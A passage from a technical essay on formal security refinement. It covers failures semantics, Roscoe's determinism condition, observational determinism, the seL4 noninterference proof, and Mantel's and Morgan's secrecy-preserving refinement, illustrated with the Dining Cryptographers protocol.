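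The specification therefore has to contain the liveness requirement. Lamport and Schneider describe a system by its possible starting states and the steps it may take, which alone would allow it to stop at any point. They add a separate condition, usually one of *fairness*, to require that certain steps actually occur. If someone approves only a list of permitted steps, the implementation has no liveness guarantee to inherit. For example, the abstract scheduler of seL4 may choose the idle thread every time, so it doesn't guarantee that any other thread will run.

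### Options that an implementation can drop

Suppose a specification allows two executions. The system drafts a payment, and then either the person cancels it or the system sends it. An implementation that always drafts and sends allows only the second execution, so it refines the specification. The person can no longer cancel, although the remaining execution breaks no rule.

*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) defines a stronger guarantee of this kind, "always possibly P". It holds if, at every point of every execution, the system has some continuation in which P eventually becomes true. Whether an execution satisfies this depends on the system's other continuations, so no single formula about individual executions can express it for all systems. The formula has to name the system, so it changes when the system does.

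Lamport doubts that anyone should require such guarantees. In his note on the paper, he considers the demand that a bank customer should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. He observes that someone without an account could get money out if a meteorite hit the machine. The customer actually wants to receive the money if they press the right buttons. This is a trace property, and refinement preserves it. The requirement in the payment example can be restated in a similar way as "if the person presses cancel before the system sends the payment, the system never sends it".

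This is good advice, but an implementation with no cancel button satisfies the new requirement trivially, because nobody ever presses cancel. Lamport answers that pressing the button is something the user does, so a model that makes it impossible is a bad model. He recommends proving possibility properties to check that the model allows the events the system cannot prevent. The implementation's model needs the same check, since refinement doesn't guarantee that these properties still hold.

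Requiring that cancelling always be *enabled* is also not enough. Lamport classes this requirement as a safety property because, in his logic, whether an action is enabled depends only on the current state and the action's definition. Refinement therefore preserves it, but an implementation can keep cancelling enabled by that definition in every state without ever including a step in which anyone cancels.

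One way to close the gap is to require systems to be *input-enabled*, meaning that they accept every input in every state. If cancel is an input, an implementer can't remove the executions in which it arrives. Accepting an input doesn't oblige the system to react to it, so the guarantee also needs a trace property specifying what must happen next.

Another way is to use a stronger refinement relation. CSP, a mathematical language for describing communicating processes, has one based on *failures*. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a finite trace and X is a set of events. It means that after s the process can settle in a state where it refuses every event in X. Failures refinement requires every trace and every failure of the concrete process to also belong to the abstract one. *Trace and Stable Failures Semantics for CSP-Agda* (2017) proves that this relation is transitive, so developers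 can chain steps as they do with ordinary refinement.

Suppose the abstract process always waits after drafting a payment and lets the person choose between "cancel" and "approve". Then (draft, {cancel}) is not among its failures. An implementation that refuses "cancel" at that point does have this failure, so it isn't a refinement, even if all its traces are allowed. But if the abstract process may decide whether to offer "cancel", then (draft, {cancel}) is one of its failures, and an implementation may refuse to cancel every time. The two abstract processes can have the same traces. Failures refinement therefore protects the choices that the specification gives to the person, while letting the implementation decide those left to the system. A process that takes internal steps forever never settles, so it has no failures to check. CSP closes this loophole by recording such endless activity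 separately.

A failure concerns only the next event, but an *impossible future* can cover longer sequences. It replaces the set of events in the pair with a set of traces, as *On Finite Bases for Weak Semantics* (2008) explains. The pair then means that after s the process can reach a state from which none of those traces is possible. For example, the set could contain all traces that end in "cancel". If the abstract process can never reach a state from which all of them are impossible, a refinement can't either, so the person can always get to a point where they can cancel. This type of refinement therefore preserves Lamport's "always possibly" guarantee.

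Failures refinement and input-enabledness do not protect the secret in the one-bit system, because the system itself chooses the output. The relation in *On Finite Bases for Weak Semantics* would protect it, because it also requires both processes to have the same finite traces. But that requirement would also rule out the program that always outputs 0, which is safe.

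## Leaving the observer nothing undetermined

The first repair requires a specification to fix everything the observer will see, so that an implementer can't leak a secret through the choices that remain. Generalized noninterference protects a secret by keeping every visible behaviour possible whatever the secret is. The stricter requirement allows only one visible behaviour, apart from differences that the observer causes. In the one-bit system, the specification "output a bit" fails this requirement, and the two constant programs meet it.

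In *Non-interference through Determinism*, Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf (1994) formulated the requirement for processes like those of CSP. In *CSP and determinism in security modelling*, Roscoe (1995) compared several confidentiality requirements that CSP can express and argued that the best type requires the observer's view to be deterministic.

### Roscoe's condition

A deterministic process in CSP doesn't have to do the same thing every time, because its user may choose among the events it offers. It does have to offer the same events whenever the same things have happened before. Roscoe (2006), in *Confluence Thanks to Extensional Determinism*, defines a process as deterministic if it never gets stuck in endless internal activity and there is no trace s and event a for which it has both

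the trace s⟨a⟩ and the failure (s, {a}).

A process that can either perform or refuse *a* after *s* might pass a test on one run and fail the same test on the next.

Before applying this definition to security, one has to remove the secret events from view. CSP's ordinary hiding operator turns them into internal steps that happen by themselves, which is wrong for events that depend on a secret user, who may act late or never. Roscoe therefore uses *lazy abstraction*. If P is the system and H the set of secret events, the observer's view is

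L(P) = (P ∥ Chaos) \ H.

Chaos represents the secret user. At each point it either accepts any secret event or stops for good. The symbol ∥ means that the two processes run together and a secret event happens only if both take part, and \ H hides those events from the observer. The system is secure if L(P) is deterministic.

Suppose a system P waits for a secret event h and then offers a visible event a. With ordinary hiding, h happens by itself and a always becomes available, so P looks deterministic. With lazy abstraction, Chaos may stop before h, and then a never becomes available. L(P) therefore has both the trace ⟨a⟩ and the failure (⟨⟩, {a}), so P fails the test. P should fail, because anyone who sees a knows that h has happened.

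As Guttman notes, this condition rules out the refinement paradox. Refining P can only refine L(P), and a deterministic process has no refinements except itself. If a refinement could no longer perform a after s, although the original could, it would have to refuse a after s. That would give it the failure (s, {a}), which the deterministic original doesn't have and a refinement may not add.

Lowe (2004) reports that Roscoe distinguished two threats, and the condition also covers both. In one, the observer is a spy who tries to learn about the secret user's behaviour without that user's knowledge. The other is the mole described earlier. If the observer's view is the same whatever the secret user does, the spy can learn nothing from it and the mole cannot signal.

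### Observational determinism

Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, adapted the idea to programs whose threads run in parallel and share memory. Such programs contain open choices even if the programmer wrote none, because the language doesn't specify which thread runs next. In one of their examples, three threads set a visible variable v to true, false and the secret h, respectively. Both final values are possible whatever h is. But if the scheduler tends to run the third thread last, v will usually end up equal to h.

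Their requirement concerns two starting configurations that differ only in secret data. Every trace from the first must look the same to the observer as every trace from the second. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, express observational determinism as a formula, which in words is:

for all traces t and t′, if t and t′ start with the same visible inputs, then their visible outputs agree throughout.

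As shown earlier, refinement preserves any requirement of this form.

How strict the requirement is depends on what "look the same" means. Zdancewic and Myers compare traces one memory location at a time. They ignore repeated values and allow one sequence to stop before the other. A program that sets x to 1 in one thread and y to 2 in another therefore passes, although either assignment may come first. Another thread could discover the order only by reading one of the locations while its value might still change. Zdancewic and Myers rule this out by requiring programs to be free of *races*, meaning the program must fix the order of any two accesses to the same location if at least one is a write.

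*Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019), notes from a lecture by the same Andrew Myers with his name misspelt, gives an example of a race that leaks a secret, h, through timing. One thread sets x to true, waits 100 units of time if h is true, and then sets x to false. A second thread waits 50 units and copies x to a visible variable. The visible variable ends up with the same value as h, because x is still true after 50 units if h is true and already false if h is false.

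Zdancewic and Myers do not try to stop an outside observer from learning about h by timing the program. A program that takes longer when h is true, and then writes the same value either way, satisfies their requirement. So does a program that runs forever when h is 1 and otherwise changes v from 0 to 1, because the sequence 0 is the beginning of the sequence 0, 1. An observer who sees v change learns that h is 0. Zdancewic and Myers accept a leak of one bit through termination so that they don't have to prove that programs terminate.

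Roscoe's condition is stricter about this case. It counts a system as nondeterministic if a visible event may or may not become available, as in the system that waits for h. It also rejects a system that chooses for itself which of two visible events comes first, whereas Zdancewic and Myers accept two writes in either order if they go to different locations. In Roscoe's model, secret events arrive while the system is running, and the observer can notice that the system refuses an event. Zdancewic and Myers instead put the secret in memory from the start and let the observer see only values.

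Giffhorn and Snelting later revised the comparison of traces in *A New Algorithm for Low-Deterministic Security*. Their checking algorithm uses a new definition of when infinite traces look alike, which they say avoids the unnecessary restrictions and soundness gaps of earlier approaches.

### Why nothing weaker works

Both requirements are severe, but in a simple model, one can prove that no milder requirement survives refinement.

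Let a system T be a set of pairs (h, v), where h is a secret and v is a visible output. T has at least two possible secrets and no visible inputs. As in the one-bit system, every secret must occur in T and in all its refinements. A system leaks if seeing some output rules out some secret. The claim is that if T has more than one output, then some refinement of T leaks.

Let v₁ and v₂ be two different outputs of T, where v₁ occurs with the secret h₁ and v₂ with the secret h₂.

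- If h₁ and h₂ are different, fix the output v₁ for h₁ and the output v₂ for h₂.
- If h₁ and h₂ are the same secret, take any other secret h₃ and one of its outputs, v₃. Since v₃ can't equal both v₁ and v₂, fix v₃ for h₃, and for h₁ fix whichever of v₁ and v₂ differs from v₃.

We then choose any permitted output for each remaining secret. The result is a refinement of T in which every secret has exactly one output and two secrets have different outputs. An observer who sees the output of one of those two secrets can rule out the other, so the refinement leaks.

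If T has just one output, every secret is paired with that output alone, so removing any pair would remove a secret. T's only refinement is therefore T itself, which doesn't leak. So the systems that keep the secret under every refinement are exactly those with a single output. Any requirement that forbids leaks and still holds after every refinement must rule out all other systems, which makes it at least as strict as observational determinism.

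If the system has visible inputs, the same argument applies to each one separately, provided that every secret can occur with it. The visible output must then depend on the visible input alone. The model doesn't cover systems that exchange many messages with their users. The proof assumes that even the smallest leak is unacceptable and that the implementer may use any refinement, including one whose choice rule reads the secret. A weaker requirement is possible only if one of these assumptions is dropped.

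### A kernel without visible open choices

The seL4 project has applied this approach to a complete operating-system kernel. It aimed to show that seL4 can divide a computer into partitions and prevent information from flowing between them except where a stated policy allows it. For example, the policy might let partition 1 send to partition 2 but not the reverse.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues formulated a security condition for this purpose in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (2012). The condition concerns two states, s and t, that look the same to a partition d, meaning that everything d may know about is identical in both. The scheduler's data must also be identical in both, as must the contents of the partition about to act if it is allowed to send to d. The kernel then takes one step from each state, and the condition requires every state s′ that could follow s to look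 the same to d as every state t′ that could follow t.

When t is the same state as s, the condition requires any two results of the same step from s to look the same to d. The specification can still leave choices open, as long as no partition can see how they were settled. Murray and colleagues explain that the specification might leave open a choice that an implementation makes by consulting confidential data, so any visible open choice implies that an insecure refinement exists. Refinement preserves their condition, as it does observational determinism.

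The abstract specification of seL4 did not meet this condition, partly because it left open which thread runs next. The real scheduler didn't isolate partitions either, and it leaked information through its decisions. The team added a new scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slices in a fixed rotation and uses priorities only within a partition. The order in which partitions run is public, so no secret depends on hiding it. This avoids the problem that van der Meyden and Zhang found with flexible schedulers.

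Other visible choices were harder to notice. In some places, the abstract specification left open decisions that programs could observe, and the C code made them using data in the kernel's memory that the specification didn't describe. In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Toby Murray, Klein and colleagues report that the attempted proof exposed each of these places as a potential leak. They made the specification more concrete there, then proved again that the C code refined it. They left open the choices that no partition could observe, such as how the kernel assigns certain internal identifiers for address spaces.

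Writing a separate deterministic specification by hand would have duplicated about 98% of the existing one, according to Trustworthy Systems' project web page, *Verified information flow security*. The team instead made the abstract specification extensible, so they could add the missing detail without copying the rest.

The team completed the proof in March 2013. They proved the security theorem for the abstract specification, then used the refinement proof to extend it to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Under the theorem, only the scheduler and partitions from which the policy permits information to flow can influence a partition's contents. Partitions may still learn how many steps the others have taken, since the fixed schedule determines this.

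The whole effort took about 51 person-months, of which 23 went to making the specification more deterministic, 2 to the new scheduler and 26 to the security proofs. Removing visible choices added work to the specification, but it took much less effort than giving up refinement and proving security directly for the C code would have. Klein and colleagues estimate that working on the abstract specification instead of the code reduced the effort by about a factor of ten.

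The C code stayed the same except for the scheduler and one minor change that simplified verification. The team dealt with other leaks by restricting how the kernel may be configured. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own reference might discover whether another partition still has one. This leak surprised some people who had worked on seL4 for years. The theorem therefore assumes that whoever sets up the system keeps a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no partition can access. It also assumes that all interrupts except the timer are off and that devices can't access memory directly. The assumptions of the original verification, such as a correct compiler, also apply.

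The proof leaves out timing channels. Partitions that share a processor cache can affect how quickly each other's programs run, and the model of the machine doesn't include this. A partition could also overrun its time slice, and so delay the next partition, by calling the kernel just before the slice ended. Klein and colleagues argue that such channels can't be eliminated completely on modern commodity hardware, so one can at best expect to reduce how much information they carry.

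### What the requirement rules out

Observational determinism rejects a program that sets a visible variable to true or false, even if the program never mentions a secret, because its output can vary. Zdancewic and Myers defend this verdict on the grounds that a choice that looks unrelated to any secret may be correlated with one. In their example, the instruction for one of the two assignments shares a line of the processor's cache with data that another program uses. If the other program's use of that data depends on a secret, the secret may affect which assignment happens last. Myers makes the same point in his lecture, using Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on processors.

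Some programs also look safer than they are. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a program that sets v to h, to 0 or to 1, and suggest that it might be acceptable if the choices are made so that v is uniformly distributed. But if the program takes each branch with probability 1/3, v is 0 with probability 2/3 when h is 0 and only 1/3 when h is 1. The value of v is then evidence about the secret h, and repeated runs with the same secret would soon reveal it. If the probabilities don't depend on h, v is uniform for both values of h only if the program never takes the branch that copies h, so it is reasonable to reject this program.

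The test rejects encryption with random keys, even when it is secure. In the earlier example, a hidden key bit k decides whether the system outputs the secret h or its opposite. If k is uniformly random and used only once, the output v is 0 with probability 1/2 whatever h is, so it carries no information about h. But two runs with the same visible inputs can have different outputs, so the system fails the test. Reclassifying the key as a visible input doesn't help, because two runs with the same key and different secrets would still have different outputs, and anyone who knew the key could read the message.

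A refinement may fix k, so a requirement that must hold under every refinement cannot depend on k being random. A system that sends encrypted messages over a public network therefore fails observational determinism, however strong its encryption is.

A designer can make an exception for particular information. Clarkson and colleagues do this for a password checker, which has to reveal whether the password was correct. Their formula compares only traces in which the check gives the same result, and requires those traces to look alike in every other respect. Refinement preserves this formula too. One could treat ciphertext similarly by comparing only traces that produce the same ciphertext. The guarantee would then cover only the system's other outputs. The security of the ciphertext would need a separate cryptographic argument and some assurance that the implementation chooses its keys at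 random.

Such exceptions are common, because few useful systems release nothing. Guttman considers noninterference so strong that it is rarely desirable. He describes how Roscoe and Michael Goldsmith extended the determinism condition to systems in which a trusted intermediary decides what to release. They hold the intermediary's behaviour fixed and require the observer's view to be otherwise deterministic. Guttman finds no comparable treatment for policies about content. His example is a buyer who may learn what the president had for breakfast, to restock the larder, but not whom she vetted for a court vacancy. The password formula shows that comparing traces can express at least some policies of this kind.

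The requirement also limits design freedom, because a specification has to settle every visible detail, including those its author would rather leave to the implementer. Much parallelism remains possible, since threads can do independent work and then wait for each other. But in some settings the requirement can't be met. Roscoe and Huang (2013), in *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, consider a version of CSP that includes time, in which many processes have no deterministic refinements. Roscoe's original definition is therefore not workable there.

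### Refinements that nobody could build

A requirement that covers every refinement also covers some that don't correspond to any real system. Murray and Lowe, in *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, show how this leads to false alarms when a system has several components. Typically, a few components are critical for security and the designer has specified them carefully. The others are unknown, so the model allows them to do anything they could do. A real system consists of some implementation of each component, but the whole model also has refinements that coordinate the components' choices in ways the components themselves could not.

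Suppose, for example, that one component of the one-bit system holds the secret h, and another, from an outside supplier, produces the visible output v without access to h. Since nobody knows what the supplier's component does, the model allows it to output either 0 or 1, so the whole system allows all four pairs of h and v. "Output the secret" is a refinement of the whole system, but no supplier could build a component that does this without access to h.

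Observational determinism raises an alarm because the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have different outputs. If the supplier's component is deterministic, it always outputs 0 or always outputs 1, so no single version of it produces both pairs. Murray and Lowe weaken the security requirement to ignore differences between pairs that no single version can produce, and they adapt existing automated tests to check the weaker requirement. The example system passes because its outputs differ only between such pairs.

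This is consistent with the proof that nothing weaker works, because the proof allowed the implementer any refinement, while Murray and Lowe consider only those that someone could assemble from separate components. Their approach therefore depends on the model being right about what each component can access. If the supplier's component can access h after all, perhaps through a cache it shares with the other component, a real system can produce both (0,0) and (1,1), and the weaker test was wrong to suppress the alarm.

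## Allowing only refinements that reveal no more

The second repair keeps visible choices in the specification, whereas observational determinism protects the secret by removing them all. It changes the definition of refinement so that an implementer may settle a choice only in ways that reveal no more to the observer than the specification would. Morgan calls this *ignorance-preserving refinement*. Under this definition, "output a bit" is an acceptable specification and "always output 0" refines it, but "output the secret" does not.

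Mantel restricted refinement so that developers would not have to wait until the end of a project to check secrecy. By then they have made all their design decisions, and blocking the leaks may leave the system so useless that the work was wasted. Mantel therefore designed two operators that take a design decision and adjust it until it is safe.

### Adjusting a design decision

Mantel's example is a system with two visible events, a and b, and one secret event, h. The events can happen in any order, each at most once. Mantel counts unfinished executions as traces, so the system has 16 traces. An observer who sees a and then b can't tell whether h happened before them, between them, after them or not at all.

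The secrecy requirement here is the *perfect security property*, which has two parts:

- If a trace is possible, the same trace without its secret events is possible too. The observer can therefore never conclude that a secret event has happened.
- If a secret event can happen at some point, then whatever the observer might see next without it, they might also see after it. The observer can therefore never conclude that it hasn't happened.

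Suppose a designer decides that b may happen only after a or h. The trace "h, b" is still possible, but b on its own is not, so an observer who sees b first knows that h has happened.

To find such problems without comparing whole traces, Mantel uses *unwinding conditions*, which concern one step at a time. The developer describes the system as a set of states and chooses an equivalence relation ~ between them, where s ~ t means that the observer can't tell s from t. The relation has to meet two conditions:

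- If a secret event leads from a reachable state s to s′, then s ~ s′.
- If s ~ t and a visible event leads from s to s′, then the same event leads from t to some t′ with s′ ~ t′.

If such a relation exists, the system has the perfect security property. The example has eight states, one for each set of events that have already happened, and the relation pairs each state without h with the state that differs only in that h has happened. The designer's decision breaks the condition on visible events because the initial state and the state after h are equivalent, but of the two, only the state after h now allows b.

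Both of Mantel's operators take the system, the relation and a list of events that the designer wants to disable, each in a particular state. They disable secret events exactly as requested, because doing so can't violate either condition. A visible event, however, has to be possible in all equivalent states or in none. The *at-least* operator disables everything on the list, and disables each visible event in all equivalent states as well. The *at-most* operator disables nothing outside the list, so it leaves a visible event enabled unless the designer has listed it for every equivalent state in which it can happen. (Mantel calls both operators "refine" and distinguishes them by a line below or above the name.)

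The designer's list has three entries: b in the initial state, and a and h in the state where only b has happened. The designer expects this second state to become unreachable.

| Version | Restriction on the order of events | Traces | Secret safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specification | None | 16 | Yes |
| The designer's decision | b only after a or h | 11 | No |
| At-least operator | b only after a | 9 | Yes |
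| At-most operator | h cannot happen while b is the only event so far | 14 | Yes |

Neither operator gives the designer quite what they asked for. The at-least operator tightens the restriction on b, while the at-most operator drops that restriction and keeps only the one on h, which was a by-product.

The results can be even further from the designer's intention. Suppose the one-bit system may output 0 or 1 at any time, even before the user enters a secret. To make it output the secret, a designer would disable the output 1 after the input 0, and the output 0 after the input 1. These two states are equivalent, so the at-least operator disables both outputs in both states, and the system never outputs anything. The at-most operator leaves both outputs enabled and returns the original system. Both results are safe, but neither is a system that always outputs 0, so a designer who wants that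 system has to specify it.

Both operators preserve trace properties, since they only remove transitions. They also preserve the unwinding conditions, so the developer needs to prove secrecy only once, at any stage of the project.

### In what sense the operators are optimal

Mantel proves that the operators are optimal for a single step when the relation is the smallest one that meets the unwinding conditions and the list contains either only secret events or a single visible event in equivalent states. Among systems that disable everything on the list and still meet the conditions for that relation, the at-least operator returns the one with the most transitions. Among those that disable nothing outside the list, the at-most operator returns the one with the fewest.

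The operators can still avoid refinements that wouldn't leak. The theorem keeps the relation fixed, but a relation that was the smallest before a step may not be the smallest afterwards. Suppose the designer first forbids h in the initial state of the example. The system can then no longer reach the state in which only h has happened, but under the old relation, that state is still equivalent to the initial one. If the designer next asks to forbid b in the initial state, the at-most operator leaves b enabled because it could still happen in that unreachable state, even though forbidding it would be safe. Developers can avoid this by computing a new smallest relation after each step, but Mantel leaves open how to do that efficiently and notes that few case studies were available to show how much it would matter.

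In a system with several observers, an adjustment that protects a secret from one observer may create a leak to another, a problem Jacob had already described. Mantel guards against this by dealing with all observers at once. The adapted at-least operator disables an event in every state connected to the listed one by a chain in which each state looks the same as the next to some observer who can see the event.

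The same approach works for other secrecy requirements that have suitable unwinding conditions, and Mantel says it extends to generalized noninterference. Under one of these requirements, forward correctability, the system must also accept every input at any time, so the operator for it ignores any request to disable an input.

### Tracking what the observer thinks possible

Mantel's operators need a description of the system state by state. Morgan works directly with the text of a program, which has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. He adds a third variable, H, called the *shadow* of h. H is the set of values that h could have as far as the observer can tell, and it always includes the actual value of h. Each kind of statement has a rule for updating H.

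| Statement | What happens to H |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | H stays the same |
| Set v to E | H keeps only the values of h for which E gives the result that the observer sees |
| Choose v from the set E | H keeps only the values of h for which E contains the result that the observer sees |
| Set h to E | H becomes the set of results that E gives for the values in H |
| Choose h from the set E | H becomes the set of everything that E could contain, given the values in H |
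| If E, then S, otherwise T | H keeps only the values of h that lead to the branch taken, and then that branch runs |

For example, let H be {0, 1, 2, 3} and let h be 2. "Set v to the remainder of h divided by 2" gives v the value 0 and shrinks H to {0, 2}. Setting v to something else afterwards doesn't make H larger, because the observer remembers the earlier value. But if the program then chooses a new h from {0, 1, 2, 3}, H contains all four values again.

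When a program offers a choice between two statements, the observer sees which of them runs. So "either set h to 0 or set h to 1" leaves H as {0} or {1}, whereas the single statement "choose h from {0, 1}" leaves it as {0, 1}. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, explains this by comparing the observer to an attacker who runs the program in a debugger. The attacker can pause between statements, see which one comes next and read the visible variables, but can't look inside a statement while it runs.

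This is a powerful observer, and Morgan argues that any practical theory of secure refinement has to assume one. Developers need to be able to change one part of a program without searching the rest of it for hidden variables, so ordinary refinements of code that mentions only visible variables must remain valid. Consider the program

set v to h; set v to 0; choose v from T,

where T contains all possible values of v. The last two statements together do the same as "choose v from T", because the choice overwrites the 0. "Choose v from T" can in turn become "do nothing", because the value v already has is in T. What remains is "set v to h". These steps change only code about visible variables, so they can't have introduced a leak. The original program must therefore have leaked h already, even though it overwrote v at once.

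By a similar argument, a test on h reveals its outcome even if both branches do nothing. This accounts for the leak that arises when two programmers implement the calls to a procedure P separately. A program that tests whether h is 0 and then calls P either way shrinks H at the test, so under the new definition it isn't equivalent to just calling P.

### The condition on refinement

Let S₁ be a specification and S₂ a proposed implementation. In Morgan's definition, S₂ refines S₁ when, from every starting state and for every outcome (v₂, h₂, H₂) of S₂, there is an outcome (v₁, h₁, H₁) of S₁ with

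v₁ = v₂, h₁ = h₂ and H₁ ⊆ H₂.

Ordinary refinement requires only that v and h match. The extra condition H₁ ⊆ H₂ means that every value the observer would think possible after the specification runs must still seem possible after the implementation runs.

This is enough to exclude "set v to h" as a refinement of "choose v from T". Suppose both programs start in a state where the hidden variable is h₀ and its shadow is H₀. Choosing v tells the observer nothing about h, so the outcomes of the specification are

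(e, h₀, H₀), for every e in T.

"Set v to h" has a single outcome,

(h₀, h₀, {h₀}).

The values of v and h match the specification's outcome with e = h₀, so this is a valid refinement in the ordinary sense. But the new definition also requires H₀ ⊆ {h₀}, which holds only if the observer knew h from the start.

Morgan reaches the same conclusion in a logic of knowledge, where P(h = C) means that the observer considers it possible that h is C. If P(h = C) holds before "choose v from T", it also holds afterwards. After "set v to h", it is guaranteed only if h was C. An implementation has to preserve every guarantee of ignorance that its specification gives, so "set v to h" does not refine "choose v from T".

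In the one-bit system, the new definition exactly separates the safe refinements from the unsafe ones. Let E(0) and E(1) be the sets of outputs a program allows for the two secrets, and suppose the observer initially considers both secrets possible. If some output belongs to only one of these sets, seeing it shrinks H to a single value. The condition therefore holds only if E(0) = E(1), which is true of exactly the three safe refinements found earlier.

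Morgan justifies comparing v, h and H together, even though the observer never sees h, by trying out weaker definitions. One compares v and H separately and ignores h. Under that definition, "choose h from {0, 1}" would refine "set h to 0", since the choice leaves the observer more ignorant. But if the next statement is "set v to h", the refined version can output 1 and the original can't.

Comparing h separately as well isn't enough either. For example, two programs might both choose h from {0, 1}, after which the first sets v to h and the second sets v to 1 − h. Each can produce both values of v and both values of h, and each reveals h completely, so they are equal under this definition. But if each program then adds h to v, the first ends with v equal to 0 or 2, while the second always ends with v equal to 1. Morgan's third example shows that H must be matched with v and h too. Without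 these restrictions, a refinement that is correct on its own could become incorrect inside a larger program.

### The Dining Cryptographers

A definition that allowed no refinements would also preserve ignorance, so Morgan had to show that his still allowed useful ones. The test case was David Chaum's Dining Cryptographers protocol. Three cryptographers have finished a meal, and the waiter tells them somebody has paid. They want to find out whether it was one of them or the National Security Agency, but if it was one of them, they don't want to reveal which.

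Each pair of cryptographers flips a coin that the third can't see. Each cryptographer then announces the exclusive-or of three bits: the two coins they can see and whether they paid. (The exclusive-or of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.) The exclusive-or of the three announcements is 1 if one of the cryptographers paid and 0 otherwise, because each coin enters it twice and cancels out.

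Let pᵢ be 1 if cryptographer i paid, and let cᵢ be the coin that cryptographer i can't see. The specification is a single assignment,

p := p₀ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂,

and Morgan derives the protocol from it as cryptographer 0 would see it. For this observer p, p₀, c₁ and c₂ are visible, and p₁, p₂ and c₀ are hidden.

The derivation depends on a lemma about encryption. Publishing the encryption of a secret refines "do nothing", and so reveals nothing, as long as the key stays hidden and every published message could have come from any secret under some key. Cryptographer 1's announcement meets this condition, because c₀ acts as a one-bit key for p₁. The derivation then takes four steps:

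1. Before the assignment to p, insert the choice of the hidden coin c₀ and the announcement s₁ = c₂ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ c₀. The lemma permits this.
2. Add s₀ = c₁ ⊕ p₀ ⊕ c₂ and s₂ = p ⊕ s₀ ⊕ s₁. Cryptographer 0 can already see everything on the right-hand sides, so these statements reveal nothing new.
3. Simplify s₂ to c₀ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ c₁, which cryptographer 2 can calculate without knowing p.
4. Replace p₀ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ by s₀ ⊕ s₁ ⊕ s₂, which has the same value.

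The result is the protocol, and since every step preserves ignorance, it needs no separate secrecy proof.

Morgan contrasts it with a version that treats the bits as integers and combines them by adding and subtracting:

s₀ = c₁ + p₀ − c₂, s₁ = c₂ + p₁ − c₀, s₂ = c₀ + p₂ − c₁.

The coins cancel here too, and the remainder of s₀ + s₁ + s₂ divided by 2 is the correct p. In the ordinary sense, this version refines the specification as well. But suppose that cryptographer 0 sees c₂ = 1 and hears cryptographer 1's announcement:

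| Did cryptographer 1 pay? (p₁) | Hidden coin (c₀) | s₁ with exclusive-or | s₁ with integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With exclusive-or, each announcement fits both values of p₁, but with integers, an announcement of 2 means that cryptographer 1 paid, and 0 means that they didn't. Only an announcement of 1 leaves p₁ hidden, so with a fair coin the protocol reveals p₁ half the time. An announcement of 2 shrinks the shadow, the set of possible values of p₁, to {1}. The specification alone would not always do this, so the refinement fails.

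The condition on H forbids fixing the hidden coin c₀, because that would expose p₁, just as fixing the hidden bit k exposed h in the earlier encryption example. But H contains no probabilities, so a heavily biased coin satisfies the condition as well as a fair one does.

The encryption lemma is also limited, because it requires as many possible keys as messages, which Morgan describes as a very strong condition. One-bit announcements with one-bit keys meet it, but a message longer than its 128-bit key doesn't, however hard the cipher is to break. The lemma therefore doesn't cover most everyday encryption.

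### No worse than the specification

A refinement proof in this theory shows that one program is, in Morgan's words, "no less secure than another", not that it is secure outright. The Dining Cryptographers' specification deliberately reveals whether one of the cryptographers paid, so trying to prove that the protocol reveals nothing would be pointless.

Someone therefore has to decide separately whether the specification itself reveals too much. Morgan does this for a waiter who initially considers every combination with at most one payer possible. Morgan proves that if the waiter learns that one of the cryptographers paid, the waiter still can't tell whether any particular one did. With only two cryptographers, the corresponding specification would be much worse for the diners, because a cryptographer who hadn't paid would know that the other had. An implementation that revealed this could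 still be a valid refinement, since the specification reveals it too.

Developers who want to guarantee that a program reveals nothing about h can start from a specification that reveals nothing, such as "choose v from T". Morgan shows that a program refines this specification, in the new sense, exactly when its possible visible results don't depend on h. This condition is a form of noninterference, and in the one-bit system it is E(0) = E(1).

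The comparison concerns the current value of h, whereas most work on noninterference concerns its initial value. "Set v to h, then choose a new h from T" therefore counts as secure in Morgan's theory, because the observer has learned the old value but knows nothing about the new one. To protect the original value, a developer has to leave h unchanged and let the program work on a hidden copy.

### A shadow for larger systems

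Morgan's programs are short and run one statement at a time. Kammüller's *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (2026 version) adapts the shadow to models of whole infrastructures, written for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its example is a public flight tracker. Aircraft detour around secret critical locations, so anyone who sees an aircraft leave its route can work out where those locations are. The secure version shows the aircraft on its planned route and stores its real position in a hidden part of the state.

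Each hidden part of the state has a shadow, a set that initially contains every possible value, and the system is secure if no step shrinks a shadow. Kammüller gives a sufficient condition for a refinement to preserve security. A refinement comes with a function that translates concrete states into abstract ones. This function must be one-to-one on the shadows, and the translated concrete shadow must equal the abstract shadow.

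This condition rules out some harmless refinements. In Kammüller's example, a developer adds a second secret, so that an aircraft makes a detour only if both the location and the flight are critical. The detours stay hidden and nothing leaks. But the abstract model has no counterpart for the new secret, so the translation can't be one-to-one and the theorem doesn't apply. The developer has to prove the new version secure from scratch.

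Kammüller proves the general equivalence between the shadow condition and noninterference only on paper rather than in Isabelle, because the statement covers state components of different types and Isabelle's logic can't express it in general. As for the lack of probabilities, Kammüller cites 2025 work by Chen, McIver and Morgan that uses the shadow's style of reasoning to measure leaks in probabilistic programs.

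### Programs that run at the same time

Parallel programs cause a further difficulty, because one program can observe another halfway through an operation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, give an example in which thread 1 may send messages to thread 2 but not receive them from it. A faulty "send" operation adds 1 to a counter of attempts before checking whether the sender has permission, and subtracts it again if the sender has none. A forbidden attempt therefore leaves the counter at its old value, and comparing the states before and after the operation shows no fault. But thread 1, running on another processor, can read the counter in between, which reveals that thread 2 tried to send something.

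Sun and colleagues therefore compare individual steps. Each step of the implementation must be one of two kinds:

- A silent step corresponds to nothing in the specification and must leave the system looking the same to every thread.
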